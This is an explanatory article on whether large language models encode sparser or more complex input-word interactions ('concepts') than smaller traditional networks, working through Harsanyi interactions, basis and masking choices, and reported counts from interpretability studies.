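# Do large language models encode sparse or complex concepts compared with traditional deep networks?

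## The question and the two hypotheses

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. To explain such a network, researchers often split its output into smaller contributions, such as the effect of one phrase, and call these contributions the concepts the network encodes. Concepts are sparse when a few of the possible contributions account for nearly all of the output. They are complex when each one involves many pieces of the input. Researchers have not settled whether language models differ in these respects from the smaller networks that preceded them, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.

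The question took its present form in April 2023, when Shen, Cheng and colleagues described two "conflicting" views in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*. The size hypothesis is that a model with far more parameters encodes more complex concepts. The training hypothesis is that more careful training gives a large model clearer and sparser concepts. The paper gives each view about half a sentence and cites nobody who holds it, so the premises need to be explained. Shen and colleagues tested only one language model, OPT-1.3B, and did not compare it with a small network. They found few concepts with a sizeable effect in OPT-1.3B.

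### Parameters, training, scores and masks

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The weights, together with some added constants, are the network's parameters, and OPT-1.3B has 1.3 billion of them. They start out random. During training a program feeds the network examples, measures the error of its output and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, over and over. For a language model the examples come from ordinary text: the model receives the first *n* words, and the error is large if it gave little probability to the word that actually came next. (Most models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difference rarely matters here.)

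A traditional deep network, in this literature, is a smaller network trained for one task. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, studied LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word, and convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over their input. Some of these judged whether a film review was favourable, and others whether a sentence was grammatical. They also studied image classifiers and multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers, used here to predict things like income from census tables. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, added more image classifiers and PointNet, which recognises three-dimensional shapes. A five-layer perceptron with 100 neurons per layer has a few tens of thousands of parameters, so OPT-1.3B is tens of thousands of times larger. The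 gap is smaller for VGG-16, one of the image classifiers, which in its usual form has about 138 million parameters, more than the smallest language models.

To compare such different machines, researchers reduce each output to one number, the inference score. Shen and colleagues used the log-odds of the target word:

*v*(*x*) = log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ]

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that word after the input *x*. A probability of one half gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.99 about 4.6. For a classifier, *p* is the probability of the correct class.

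Masking words shows where the score comes from. Shen and colleagues took the text "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", which a model should continue with "beginner". Replacing "green" with a neutral filler removes the idiom, even though "hand" remains. An interaction between the two words is the part of the score that disappears because they no longer occur together. The order of an interaction is the number of input variables in it. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to mask *n* words, or 1,024 for ten words.

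Ren and colleagues found that the value used to mask an input affects how sparse the interactions look, and studies use different values. Shen and colleagues used the model's padding token, a placeholder without meaning. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, replaced a word's internal representation with a vector that stands for no information. Li and Zhang used the average value of each variable for tables and most images, but zero for handwritten digits. Any difference in sparsity between a language model and an image classifier may therefore partly reflect how their inputs were masked.

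### From "can represent" to "does represent"

The size hypothesis rests on three premises: that language models have far more parameters than traditional deep networks, that more parameters allow a network to represent more intricate functions, and that a network able to represent such functions will do so after training.

The premise about parameter counts is undisputed, and the one about capacity is nearly as secure. The weak step is inferring that a network uses the capacity it has. Many different parameter settings fit the same training data, and what the network encodes depends on which of them training finds. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes this in terms of a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent a very wide range of solutions but is biased towards some of them. For example, a polynomial with terms up to the tenth power can produce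 a wild curve, but if the fitting procedure penalises the higher powers, the result will still be a straight line when the data points lie on one.

Some researchers go further and reverse the premise. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and that bigger models do so more strongly. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), citing recent work, likewise reports that larger networks often favour simpler solutions despite their expressive power. If this holds for language models, extra parameters would make concepts simpler. But this is only a proposed tendency. Teney and Jiang (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, build on evidence that the preference stems from a common design choice, the ReLU activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer).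 They got better results on some tasks, including tabular data and regression, with learned activation functions that favour more complex solutions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) adds that simplicity is probably one of many biases in systems such as GPT-4.

A small experiment shows how size can affect the way a network learns without determining the kind of solution it ends up with. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares networks of 85.9 million and 0.53 million parameters on a task that requires distinguishing ABA patterns from ABB patterns. The larger network first reached 95% accuracy by a statistical route, and signs of a symbolic solution, one that tracks the abstract pattern, appeared only about 6.5 times later. In the smaller network, accuracy and the symbolic signs rose together. However, the experiment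 covers only one artificial task with a vocabulary of 50 items, and the symbolic signs don't measure the number of interactions or their order.

### From "better trained" to "sparser"

The training hypothesis is similar. Language models are trained on more data and with better optimisation than traditional networks were. According to the hypothesis, this removes accidental patterns, which fit only the training sample, and leaves a small number of strong ones.

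Two studies support the idea that training conditions matter. Li and Zhang gave random labels to part of a training set and found that perceptrons then learned patterns that carried over less well from one input to another. Ren and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and switched to adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to mislead it. The networks then needed fewer interactions to account for the same share of the effect, so training can make interactions sparser without a change in network size. However, adversarial training is a specific technique, and this result does not show that more data and more care in general would do the same.

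The weak step is the one from removing accidents to having few patterns left. The total falls only if training does not add genuine patterns as fast as it removes accidental ones, and language has a great many genuine patterns to add. A theory by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, makes the difficulty precise. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, with an expected cost for each candidate solution *p* of

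cost(*p*) = *L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every candidate. *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the solution predicts imperfectly.

Suppose a simple solution takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution takes 600 bits in total and the complex one 1,100. With 10,000 examples, they take 5,100 and 2,000. A learner that prefers the smaller total would switch to the complex solution at 2,250 examples. More data therefore pushes such a learner towards the more complex solution whenever that solution predicts better, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the training hypothesis.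 Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours (a simple clue to the label) and small watermarks (a complicated one), and the networks shifted between clues in the order the theory predicted. They measured complexity as description length in bits rather than as interaction order, and their networks classified images, so the result bears on language models only by analogy.

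The length of training raises the same doubt as the amount of data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from 2019 in which networks first learned a linear function, then increasingly complex ones as training went on. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower set of examples) first removed noise-like interactions and then, if it continued, introduced new ones. "More careful training" covers cleaner data, more data, longer training and better optimisation, and there is no reason to expect all of these to change sparsity in the same direction.

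### Sparse and complex are not opposites

The two hypotheses concern different quantities, so they don't necessarily conflict. Sparsity depends on how many interactions account for the effect, and complexity depends on how many variables each interaction involves. Zhang and colleagues give "force" and "mass" as a simple pattern of two words, and "laws", "between", "force", "mass" and "and" as a complex pattern of five. A model could rely on a few patterns or hundreds, whether they are simple or complex.

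Toy functions make the distinction exact. Ren and colleagues used the function *y* = *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₃*x*₄*x*₅ + *x*₄*x*₆, in which each variable is 1 when present and 0 when masked. A product equals 1 only if all of its variables are present, so every term is one interaction. With all six variables present *y* is 3. Mask *x*₃ and two terms vanish, which leaves 1. Six variables allow 63 non-empty sets, and functions of the same type cover all four cases:

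| Case | Inference score | Interactions, out of 63 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few simple | *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₄*x*₆ | 2 | 2 |
| Few complex | *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 2 | 4 |
| Many simple | the sum of all products of two variables | 15 | 2 |
| Many complex | the sum of all products of four variables | 15 | 4 |

If a language model's interactions were few and complex, they would support both hypotheses, or at least their conclusions, while many simple interactions would count against both. Finding only that the interactions are sparse would not test the size hypothesis, because sparsity does not show their order.

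### What each hypothesis predicts

The claims differ about causes. In their strict forms, where only size or only training matters, they predict the following.

| Change | Quantity | Size hypothesis | Training hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same training | Number of interactions | Left open | No change |
| Larger model, same training | Order | Rises | No change |
| Better training, same size | Number of interactions | No change | Falls |
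| Better training, same size | Order | No change | Falls, if the accidental patterns are mostly the high-order ones |

"More complex" does not mean "more numerous", so a larger model could have more or fewer interactions, though many people would probably expect them to be both more complex and more numerous. The condition on order under the training hypothesis is also an extra assumption, because "sparser" describes the number of interactions and implies something about their order only if accidental patterns tend to involve many words.

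OPT-1.3B and an LSTM that classifies film reviews differ in size and training, but also in architecture, task, data and possibly the mask. If the language model has fewer interactions, the reason could be better training or a stronger preference for simple fits in bigger networks. If its interactions are of higher order, the reason could be greater capacity or, along the lines of Marty and colleagues' theory, the quantity of data. The task might explain either result. Li and Zhang trained image classifiers on pictures in which every bird was blue and every background red, and the networks largely stopped relying on interactions between image regions because colour was enough.

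Comparing more models cannot isolate the effect of parameter count if the models also differ in other ways. Lou and colleagues compared language models from several families, including Qwen, LLaMA and BERT, which vary in architecture, data and training recipe as well as size. That suited their question of whether different models share interactions. A comparison within one family isolates the effect of size better. According to *OPT* (2022), Meta AI trained models of this family at sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, so the family includes models both smaller and larger than Shen and colleagues' model.

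The best-suited design in this respect is Pythia, a suite of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research on size and training. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. The suite includes 154 saved copies of each model from throughout training, so researchers can compare sizes at the same point in training or follow one model over time. A second set of eight, trained on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed, also allows a limited test of data quality. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still relies on Pythia for its consistent architecture and closely spaced copies.

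Even among the Pythia models, "same training" has more than one meaning. Each model is trained on 300 billion tokens, but that is over 4,000 per parameter for the smallest and about 25 for the largest, so they are not equally trained relative to their capacity. The learning rate also differs between sizes. If the largest model had more high-order interactions at the end of its run, a defender of the training hypothesis could reply that its training was simply less complete. Comparing copies of the two models that predict text equally well, instead of copies trained on the same amount of text, would test that reply.

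## Interactions between input words as a definition of concept

Comparing two models this way requires a rule that turns their scores on masked sentences into a list of interactions. Ren and colleagues took their rule from game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 to measure what a group of players gains by acting together. In their version, the players are input words and the gain is a change in the inference score.

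### The formula and an example

The interaction of a set *S* of words, also known as its Harsanyi dividend, is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)<sup>|*S*|−|*T*|</sup> *v*(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*

Here *x*<sub>*T*</sub> is the input with only the words in *T* unmasked, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. For two words *a* and *b*, the formula becomes *v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(∅), where ∅ means both are masked. The formula adds *v*(∅) back because subtracting the two single-word scores removes it twice.

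Take the "green hand" sentence again, with "beginner" as the target word, and mask only "green", "hand" and "painting". The scores below are invented and count from the score with all three words masked, which is therefore 0. (Shifting every score by the same amount changes only the term for the empty set.)

| Unmasked words | Score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.2 |
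| hand | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| painting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| green, hand | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.7 |
| green, painting | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 |
| hand, painting | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 |
| all three | 3.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0 |

The idiom accounts for 2.7 of the 3.5 points. "Painting" adds 0.5 whether or not the idiom is there, so it interacts with nothing.

Researchers then separate salient interactions from negligible ones. Li and Zhang set the threshold at 5% of the strongest effect, which is 0.135 in this example. The effect of "hand" alone falls below it, and the three remaining interactions add up to 3.4. Because the threshold is relative, one very strong interaction can reduce the number that count as salient. If the idiom's effect were 27 instead of 2.7 and the other effects stayed the same, the threshold would be 1.35 and only the idiom would count as salient.

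The more familiar Shapley value hides this structure because it gives each word a single number. It divides each interaction equally among its members, so "green" would get 1.55, "hand" 1.45 and "painting" 0.5, which doesn't show that the first two words matter mainly as a pair. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from a BERT model trained to judge film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect, but their interaction was strongly positive. The whole sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

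### Why the interactions always add up

Mask "hand" in the invented example, and the terms that remain are 0.2 for "green", 0.5 for "painting" and 0 for the pair. They add up to 0.7, which is the score of that masked sentence. The same holds for every way of masking the input:

*v*(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>) = Σ *I*(*S*), summed over all subsets *S* of *T*

This property is called universal matching. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) proves it by writing out every interaction in the sum and counting how often each score occurs. The score of a smaller set *L*, with *k* words fewer than *T*, occurs once for every set between *L* and *T*. The signs alternate, so these occurrences add up to (1 − 1)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 0, and only the score of *T* itself is left.

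This proof holds for any set of scores, not only those from a neural network. The formula rewrites 2<sup>*n*</sup> scores as 2<sup>*n*</sup> interactions, so the interactions would match eight random numbers just as exactly. Shen and colleagues therefore state the matching as a theorem and sparsity as a separate remark based on earlier experiments. A later theorem derives sparsity, but only under added conditions on how the network responds to masking. So when a paper reports that interactions reproduce a model's output on every masked sentence, the informative part is how few interactions were enough.

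Random scores would give very few interactions near zero, and even a little randomness makes the interactions less sparse. Chen and colleagues showed that if every score contains independent noise with variance σ², an interaction of *k* words contains noise with variance 2<sup>*k*</sup>σ². For ten words, the standard deviation of the noise is 32 times that of a single score. In the small example, raising the score for "green" and "painting" from 0.7 to 0.85 changes their interaction to 0.15 and that of all three words to −0.15. Both pass the threshold, so the number of salient interactions rises from three to five.

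*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) explains that the formula is the only measure of AND effects that satisfies universal matching. Solving the equations in order shows why. The fully masked score determines the term for the empty set, each single-word score then determines one more term, and so on up to the whole sentence. But the formula is unique only if we require every term to be an AND, present when all of its words are unmasked and absent otherwise.

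### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

Suppose a film review contains the words "boring" and "disappointing", and either word alone lowers the score by 2, with no further loss when both occur. The AND formula gives −2 for each word and −2 + 2 + 2 = +2 for the pair. The +2 corrects for counting the same loss twice and does not mean that the two words together praise the film.

The number of corrections grows with the number of words. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of *n* words is unmasked and 0 otherwise. Each single word then has an interaction of 1, each pair −1, each triple 1, and so on through all 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 non-empty sets. These interactions are all equally strong, so a threshold removes none. Yet the rule is simple, and a single OR interaction, which is present when at least one of its words is unmasked, expresses all of it.

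Parity is a more extreme case. Let the score be 1 if an odd number of words is unmasked and 0 if the number is even. A single word has an interaction of 1. A pair has 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and a triple has 1 − 0 + 3 = 4, since its three pairs score 0 and its three single words score 1 each. In general

*I*(*S*) = (−2)<sup>|*S*|−1</sup>

for every non-empty set. With ten words the largest interaction is −512, although the score never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Applying the 5% threshold leaves 386 of the 1,023 interactions, and these are all sets of six or more words, so they give the wrong score for a sentence in which only one word is unmasked.

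Parity is simple in a different basis. A basis is a collection of functions whose weighted sums can produce any score. In the AND basis, each function is 1 when all words in a given set are unmasked and 0 otherwise. In the Fourier basis, each function is +1 when an even number of the set's words are unmasked and −1 when the number is odd, so parity needs only one term besides a constant. The following table counts the non-constant terms for ten words.

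| The score is 1 when | AND basis | OR basis | Fourier basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten words are unmasked | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| at least one word is unmasked | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| an odd number of words is unmasked | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

Saying that a model has sparse interactions is therefore incomplete without naming the basis, a point that is standard in mathematics. In *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis*, Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett (2025) use AND and parity to illustrate how sensitive sparsity is to this choice ("De Morgan basis" is another name for the AND basis). The choice also matters outside toy functions. In *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases*, Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues (2020) modelled what bidders in an auction would pay for different bundles of goods. A basis suited to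 goods that replace or complement each other needed only half as many terms as the ordinary Fourier basis.

Language contains all three kinds of relation. Idioms resemble AND, and synonyms resemble OR. Double negatives are close to parity, since each negation reverses the meaning, as in "never fails".

The choice of basis matters more for higher-order interactions. *ProxySPEX (2025)* converts a Fourier term on a set of words into AND terms on that set and all of its subsets. A Fourier term on two words can therefore become at most 4 AND terms, including the constant, while a term on ten words can become 1,024. If a model relies on pairs and triples, it will look fairly sparse in both bases. The highest order present is also the same in both, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues note, so it is a more robust measure than the number of terms.

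There is some evidence that language models are also sparse in the Fourier basis. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) used this basis to explain a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found that a small set of interactions reproduced the model's outputs well. It chose the Fourier basis because an earlier algorithm for the AND basis had failed in practice, where noise grew too large. The result supports the general idea that few interactions suffice, but its interaction counts cannot be compared with counts of AND interactions.

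Tolerating small errors complicates the comparison further, because it shortens the list much more in some bases than in others. The function that is 1 only when all *n* words are unmasked has 2<sup>*n*</sup> Fourier terms, but if the approximation may miss each value by up to one third, the number needed grows only in proportion to *n*². Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that such savings are much more limited in the AND basis. Their theorem does not transfer directly to language models, because it covers only functions whose value is always 0 or 1, and a model's score can be any number. Still, every study of sparsity in real networks tolerates some error, and how much this shortens the list depends partly on the basis.

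### Searching for the sparsest account

A real score probably mixes AND and OR relations, and Li and Zhang proposed to use both kinds of interaction at once. If *N* is the set of all words and *N*∖*T* is what remains after masking *T*, the OR interaction of a non-empty set is

*I*<sub>or</sub>(*S*) = −Σ (−1)<sup>|*S*|−|*T*|</sup> *v*<sub>or</sub>(*x*<sub>*N*∖*T*</sub>), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*

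For "boring" and "disappointing", this gives −(−2 + 2 + 2 + 0) = −2 for the pair and 0 for each word alone, as desired.

The difficulty is deciding how much of the score to explain in each way. Chen and colleagues write the two parts as

*v*<sub>and</sub>(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>) = ½*v*(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>) + γ<sub>*T*</sub>  and  *v*<sub>or</sub>(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>) = ½*v*(*x*<sub>*T*</sub>) − γ<sub>*T*</sub>

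with one adjustable number γ<sub>*T*</sub> for each way of masking the input, or 1,024 numbers for ten words. They compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. The two parts always add up to the score, so universal matching holds for every choice of γ and cannot help to pick one. In the standard method a program adjusts the numbers to make the sum of all absolute interaction effects as small as possible. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions (2024)* uses the same objective.

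Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a function of five variables, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₃*x*₄ + (*x*₄ or *x*₅). Three AND interactions and one OR interaction explain it. Using only AND interactions takes six, because "*x*₄ or *x*₅" must be written as *x*₄ + *x*₅ − *x*₄*x*₅. Each interaction has strength 1, so the total strengths are 4 and 6, and the search would select the explanation with four interactions.

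This means the method optimises interactions for sparsity and then measures how sparse they are. Chen and colleagues found that their optimised interactions were sparser than those from the plain AND formula on the same networks, so some of the reported sparsity comes from the optimisation.

Searching for a sparse split between AND and OR interactions cannot account for all of the sparsity. With ten input words, almost any table of random scores would still need 1,024 terms for an exact match, however the scores were split. A result of a few dozen terms would therefore reflect a real property of the network. The percentage of interactions that are zero is less reliable evidence, because including OR interactions doubles the list to 2,048, and even random scores could then leave half of the interactions at exactly zero.

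Allowing for error shortens the list again. Li and Zhang let the fitted score of each masked sentence differ from the real one by up to 5% of the gap between the scores of the full and fully masked inputs. In the "green hand" example, that is 5% of 3.5, or 0.175, which would be enough to remove the effect of "hand" entirely and to undo the disturbance of 0.15 that created two extra interactions. Removing the disturbance seems reasonable if it is noise, but the same rule also deletes genuine weak effects. Chen and colleagues used a stricter limit of 2%. A comparison between a language model and a traditional deep network would need the same search, allowance and threshold for both.

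What the method finds is also less stable than its sparsity suggests. Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on the same BERT model and the same sentence, starting from different random values of γ, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each kind. For the smaller of two BERT models, the runs shared 11% of AND interactions and 16% of OR interactions. For the larger they shared 18% and 21%. Ten words have 1,024 possible AND interactions, so two lists of 100 drawn at random would overlap by about 10%, and the lowest figure is hardly better than chance. (A list of 100 may include many weak interactions, whose ranking means little, so the strongest few could be more stable than this.)

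A two-word example shows how such disagreement can arise. If the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, one account has two single-word effects of 1, and another has an AND interaction of 1 and an OR interaction of 1, both between the two words. In the second account, unmasking one word triggers only the OR, which gives 1, and unmasking both also triggers the AND, which gives 2. Both accounts match every score and have the same total strength, so the search cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity is serious for the question of whether larger models have more complex concepts, because the accounts are equally sparse but the first contains only interactions of order 1 and the second only interactions of order 2.

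Chen and colleagues address this by analysing several networks together. For each set of words, their objective penalises mainly the strongest effect found in any of the networks, so an interaction already present in one network adds little to the penalty when it appears in the others. In one sentence analysed in detail, two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under this method and 16 under the older one. This method has a milder form of the earlier problem. Because it favours agreement between networks, it will find more agreement, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that the models independently learned the same patterns.

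### Masked words and words left alone

Every score in the formula except the full sentence's comes from an altered input. Chen and colleagues replaced a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with the embedding of a special token. Kang, Butler and colleagues inserted a mask token. One can also delete the word, or average the score over plausible replacements. These methods measure different things, and a filler that is neutral for one model may be unusual for another whose training data rarely included it.

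The choice of masking value can determine whether a function looks sparse. Suppose the score is the product of two numbers, both equal to 1 in the input. If masking sets a number to 0, the scores with both numbers masked, only the first masked, only the second masked, and neither masked are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so there is a single interaction of 1 between the two. If masking sets a number to an average value of ½, the scores are ¼, ½, ½ and 1, so each number alone and the pair all have an effect of ¼. For a product of ten such numbers, the first kind of masking still gives one interaction, while the second gives 1,023, all equally strong. Li and Zhang's experiments include both kinds of masking.

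Masking is closely tied to the choice of basis. Chen and colleagues point out that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if one swaps the masked and unmasked states. How one defines the absence of a word therefore partly determines which patterns look simple.

The number of model runs doubles with each additional word to be masked, so Chen and colleagues usually selected 8 to 10 words per input to mask and left the others in place as background. For the language models, they took at least the first 30 words of a passage and selected 10 that carried meaning. They claim only that the resulting interactions describe the relations among the selected words. They also tested 15-token sentences with every token included, which requires 32,768 masked versions per sentence, and the salient interactions still matched the model's scores well.

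However, background words can change the order of an interaction. In the "green hand" example, if "hand" is never masked, the effect of "green" becomes 3.0 − 0.1 = 2.9, and its interaction with "painting" is still 0. The same model's two-word idiom now appears as a single-word effect. Selecting only ten of thirty words can therefore make a model's concepts look simpler than they are, so a comparison of order between models should use the same words for each.

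### Does such a set of words deserve the name "concept"?

Li and Zhang themselves raised the most obvious objection. The interactions add up to the output of any function, so *I*(*S*) might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no counterpart in what the network has learned. They responded with four requirements that a real concept should meet but that the formula does not guarantee.

- **Sparsity.** A few salient interactions should explain the score for a given input.
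- **Transfer between inputs.** The same interactions should be salient for different inputs of the same category. Li and Zhang collect the most frequent ones into a dictionary and measure what share of each input's salient interactions it covers.
- **Transfer between networks.** A second network trained for the same task should have many of the same salient interactions.
- **Discrimination.** An interaction should consistently push the score in one direction. If it is salient for ten images of birds and raises the "bird" score in nine of them, its discrimination power is 0.9. The lowest possible value is 0.5.

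In their experiments, well-trained networks usually met all four requirements. The failures of some networks are perhaps more telling. Li and Zhang trained perceptrons to infer a location from the strength of wireless signals, and mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the training inputs. Discrimination and transfer between inputs both fell, as they did when the labels were wrong. These networks' interactions still added up to the score exactly, so the requirements test more than whether the interactions add up.

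These tests do not cover everything that people usually mean by a concept. Someone who has the concept of a beginner can recognise it in "novice" and "newcomer" as well as in "green hand". The formula treats these as different sets of words, even if the model represents them in the same way internally. It also does not assign a meaning to any set, so a person has to interpret the interaction by looking at "green", "hand" and the target word. The discrimination requirement matters because the same pair of words could have a different effect in a sentence about someone who painted a hand green.

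The researchers who use the term concede much of this. Chen and colleagues write that there is no widely accepted definition of a concept encoded by a network, because nobody can define human concepts mathematically. They also consider sparsity and universal matching insufficient, and call an interaction faithful only if it appears in several networks. Li and Zhang conclude that, despite their results, it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network.

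## How many interactions traditional networks and language models use

When Shen and colleagues studied this question in 2023, the evidence that networks use few interactions came almost entirely from small networks. Counts for language models came later and now cover models with up to 72 billion parameters. Every count depends on how many input variables the researchers analysed and what threshold they used to separate salient effects from negligible ones, so comparing the raw numbers would be misleading.

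### Counts in traditional networks

Li and Zhang counted interactions in networks that were each right more than 97% of the time. Perceptrons classified final positions in tic-tac-toe or inferred a location from wireless signals. Image classifiers recognised the digit three or detected glasses in photographs of faces, and two point-cloud networks recognised three-dimensional shapes.

An image has far too many pixels to mask every combination, so Li and Zhang marked 8 to 10 meaningful parts in each image or shape and masked combinations of those instead. A face had nine parts: the forehead, hair, nose, mouth, chin, two eyes and two cheeks. When they sorted the interactions from strongest to weakest, the strength fell quickly towards zero. About 20 to 80 interactions per input were more than 5% as strong as the strongest one.

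Marking the parts by hand could make a network look simpler than it is, because a person has already grouped the pixels into nameable parts. Li and Zhang therefore repeated the test on faces, using image regions that an algorithm had segmented. The interactions of two ResNet image classifiers were still sparse.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give more precise counts in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They masked 10 patches in each digit and 12 in each photograph, and found about 21.8 salient AND and OR interactions per digit and about 45.6 per photograph.

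Cheng and colleagues set their threshold at 5% of the strongest effect in any of the images, which is stricter than Li and Zhang's threshold of 5% of the strongest effect in the same image. If the strongest effect in any image is 10 but the strongest in one particular image is 2, Cheng and colleagues' rule excludes effects below 0.5 in that image, while Li and Zhang's excludes only those below 0.1. The stricter rule can never give a higher count, so the threshold may account for part of the difference between 21.8 and the upper end of the 20–80 range.

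These numbers also cover only the interactions that reach the output. Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to find the interactions present there. In most networks, the early and middle layers contained many extra interactions that the later layers removed. A network with few interactions at its output may therefore have computed many more in earlier layers.

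### Counts in language models

Shen and colleagues had OPT-1.3B generate sentences about subjects such as physics, medicine and art, and then analysed how it chose a particular next word. The sorted curves of interaction strength looked like those of the smaller networks, with a few strong interactions and a long tail near zero. They tested how well the strongest 50, 100, 150 or 200 interactions reproduced the model's scores on masked versions of a sentence, but did not state a threshold for salience or count the salient interactions.

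To measure the error, they sorted the masked versions by score and took the standard deviation of the errors within groups of 50 neighbours. The approximation followed the real scores closely, and the error usually fell as they included more interactions. But a standard deviation only measures how much the errors in a group differ from each other. If the approximation were too high by exactly 1 for all 50 versions, the measured error would be 0.

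Whether 200 interactions are "few" depends on the length of the input. They would be a fifth of the 1,024 possible AND interactions for a ten-word input, but 0.6% of those possible for a fifteen-word input.

Some examples are extremely sparse. In a sentence about Newton's laws that ended "in a straight", the word "straight" alone contributed 9.65 to the score for "line", while the next strongest effect was 0.62. With a threshold of 10% of the strongest effect, this prediction would have only one salient interaction. This sparsity probably reflects the sentence more than the model, since almost any system that predicts text would continue it the same way.

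The score may also make language models look sparser. A two-class classifier with no information about the input gives each class a probability of one half, a log-odds score of 0. A language model with no information about the next word might give the correct word a probability of 1 in 50,000, a score of about −10.8. One decisive word can therefore raise the score a lot, which also raises a relative threshold.

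Two studies from 2026 cover newer models. Lou and colleagues compared language models from several families and found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues studied 50 openly available language models with multiple-choice questions. They masked the words of the question and the answer options, but not the surrounding template (labels such as "Answer:"). The strongest 3% or 5% of the AND and OR interactions were enough to match the models' scores closely on all masked versions.

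A few per cent of the possible interactions can still be hundreds. One of their questions is "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with four one-word options, which gives 13 words to mask and 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions. The top 3% is about 490 interactions and the top 5% about 820, many times more than Cheng and colleagues counted in an image. But Qin and colleagues chose these percentages in advance and did not look for the smallest number that would work, so a shorter list might have matched almost as well.

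### Whether the same interactions recur

A short list of interactions is less informative if it changes with every input. Li and Zhang tested whether it does by compiling dictionaries of the most frequent interactions in a category, such as motorbikes. When interactions counted as salient above 10% of the strongest effect, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60–80% of the salient interactions in an average input. At the usual 5% threshold, the same coverage required 40 to 150 interactions. A face with nine parts has 512 possible AND interactions, so 100 picked at random would cover only about 20% of the salient ones.

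Some of the categories were narrow. Tic-tac-toe can be won in eight ways, but Li and Zhang used only positions in which the player had completed the middle row. A dictionary for all wins would probably have to be larger, because a diagonal win depends on different squares.

Shen and colleagues ran a related test on OPT-1.3B. They took pairs of sentences that should lead to the same next word, such as two ways of saying that diabetes affects how the body uses glucose. For each sentence they selected the *M* strongest interactions and kept those made up of words that occur in both sentences. They then calculated

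similarity = Σ min(*a*, *b*) / Σ max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the same interaction in the two sentences, and positive and negative effects count separately. An interaction with a strength of 3 in one sentence and 2 in the other adds 2 to the top of the fraction and 3 to the bottom. If its effect has opposite signs in the two sentences, it adds nothing to the top.

| Strongest interactions taken from each sentence | Average similarity |
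|---|---|
| 5 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.528 |
| 15 | 0.476 |
| 20 | 0.454 |
| 25 | 0.433 |
| 30 | 0.416 |

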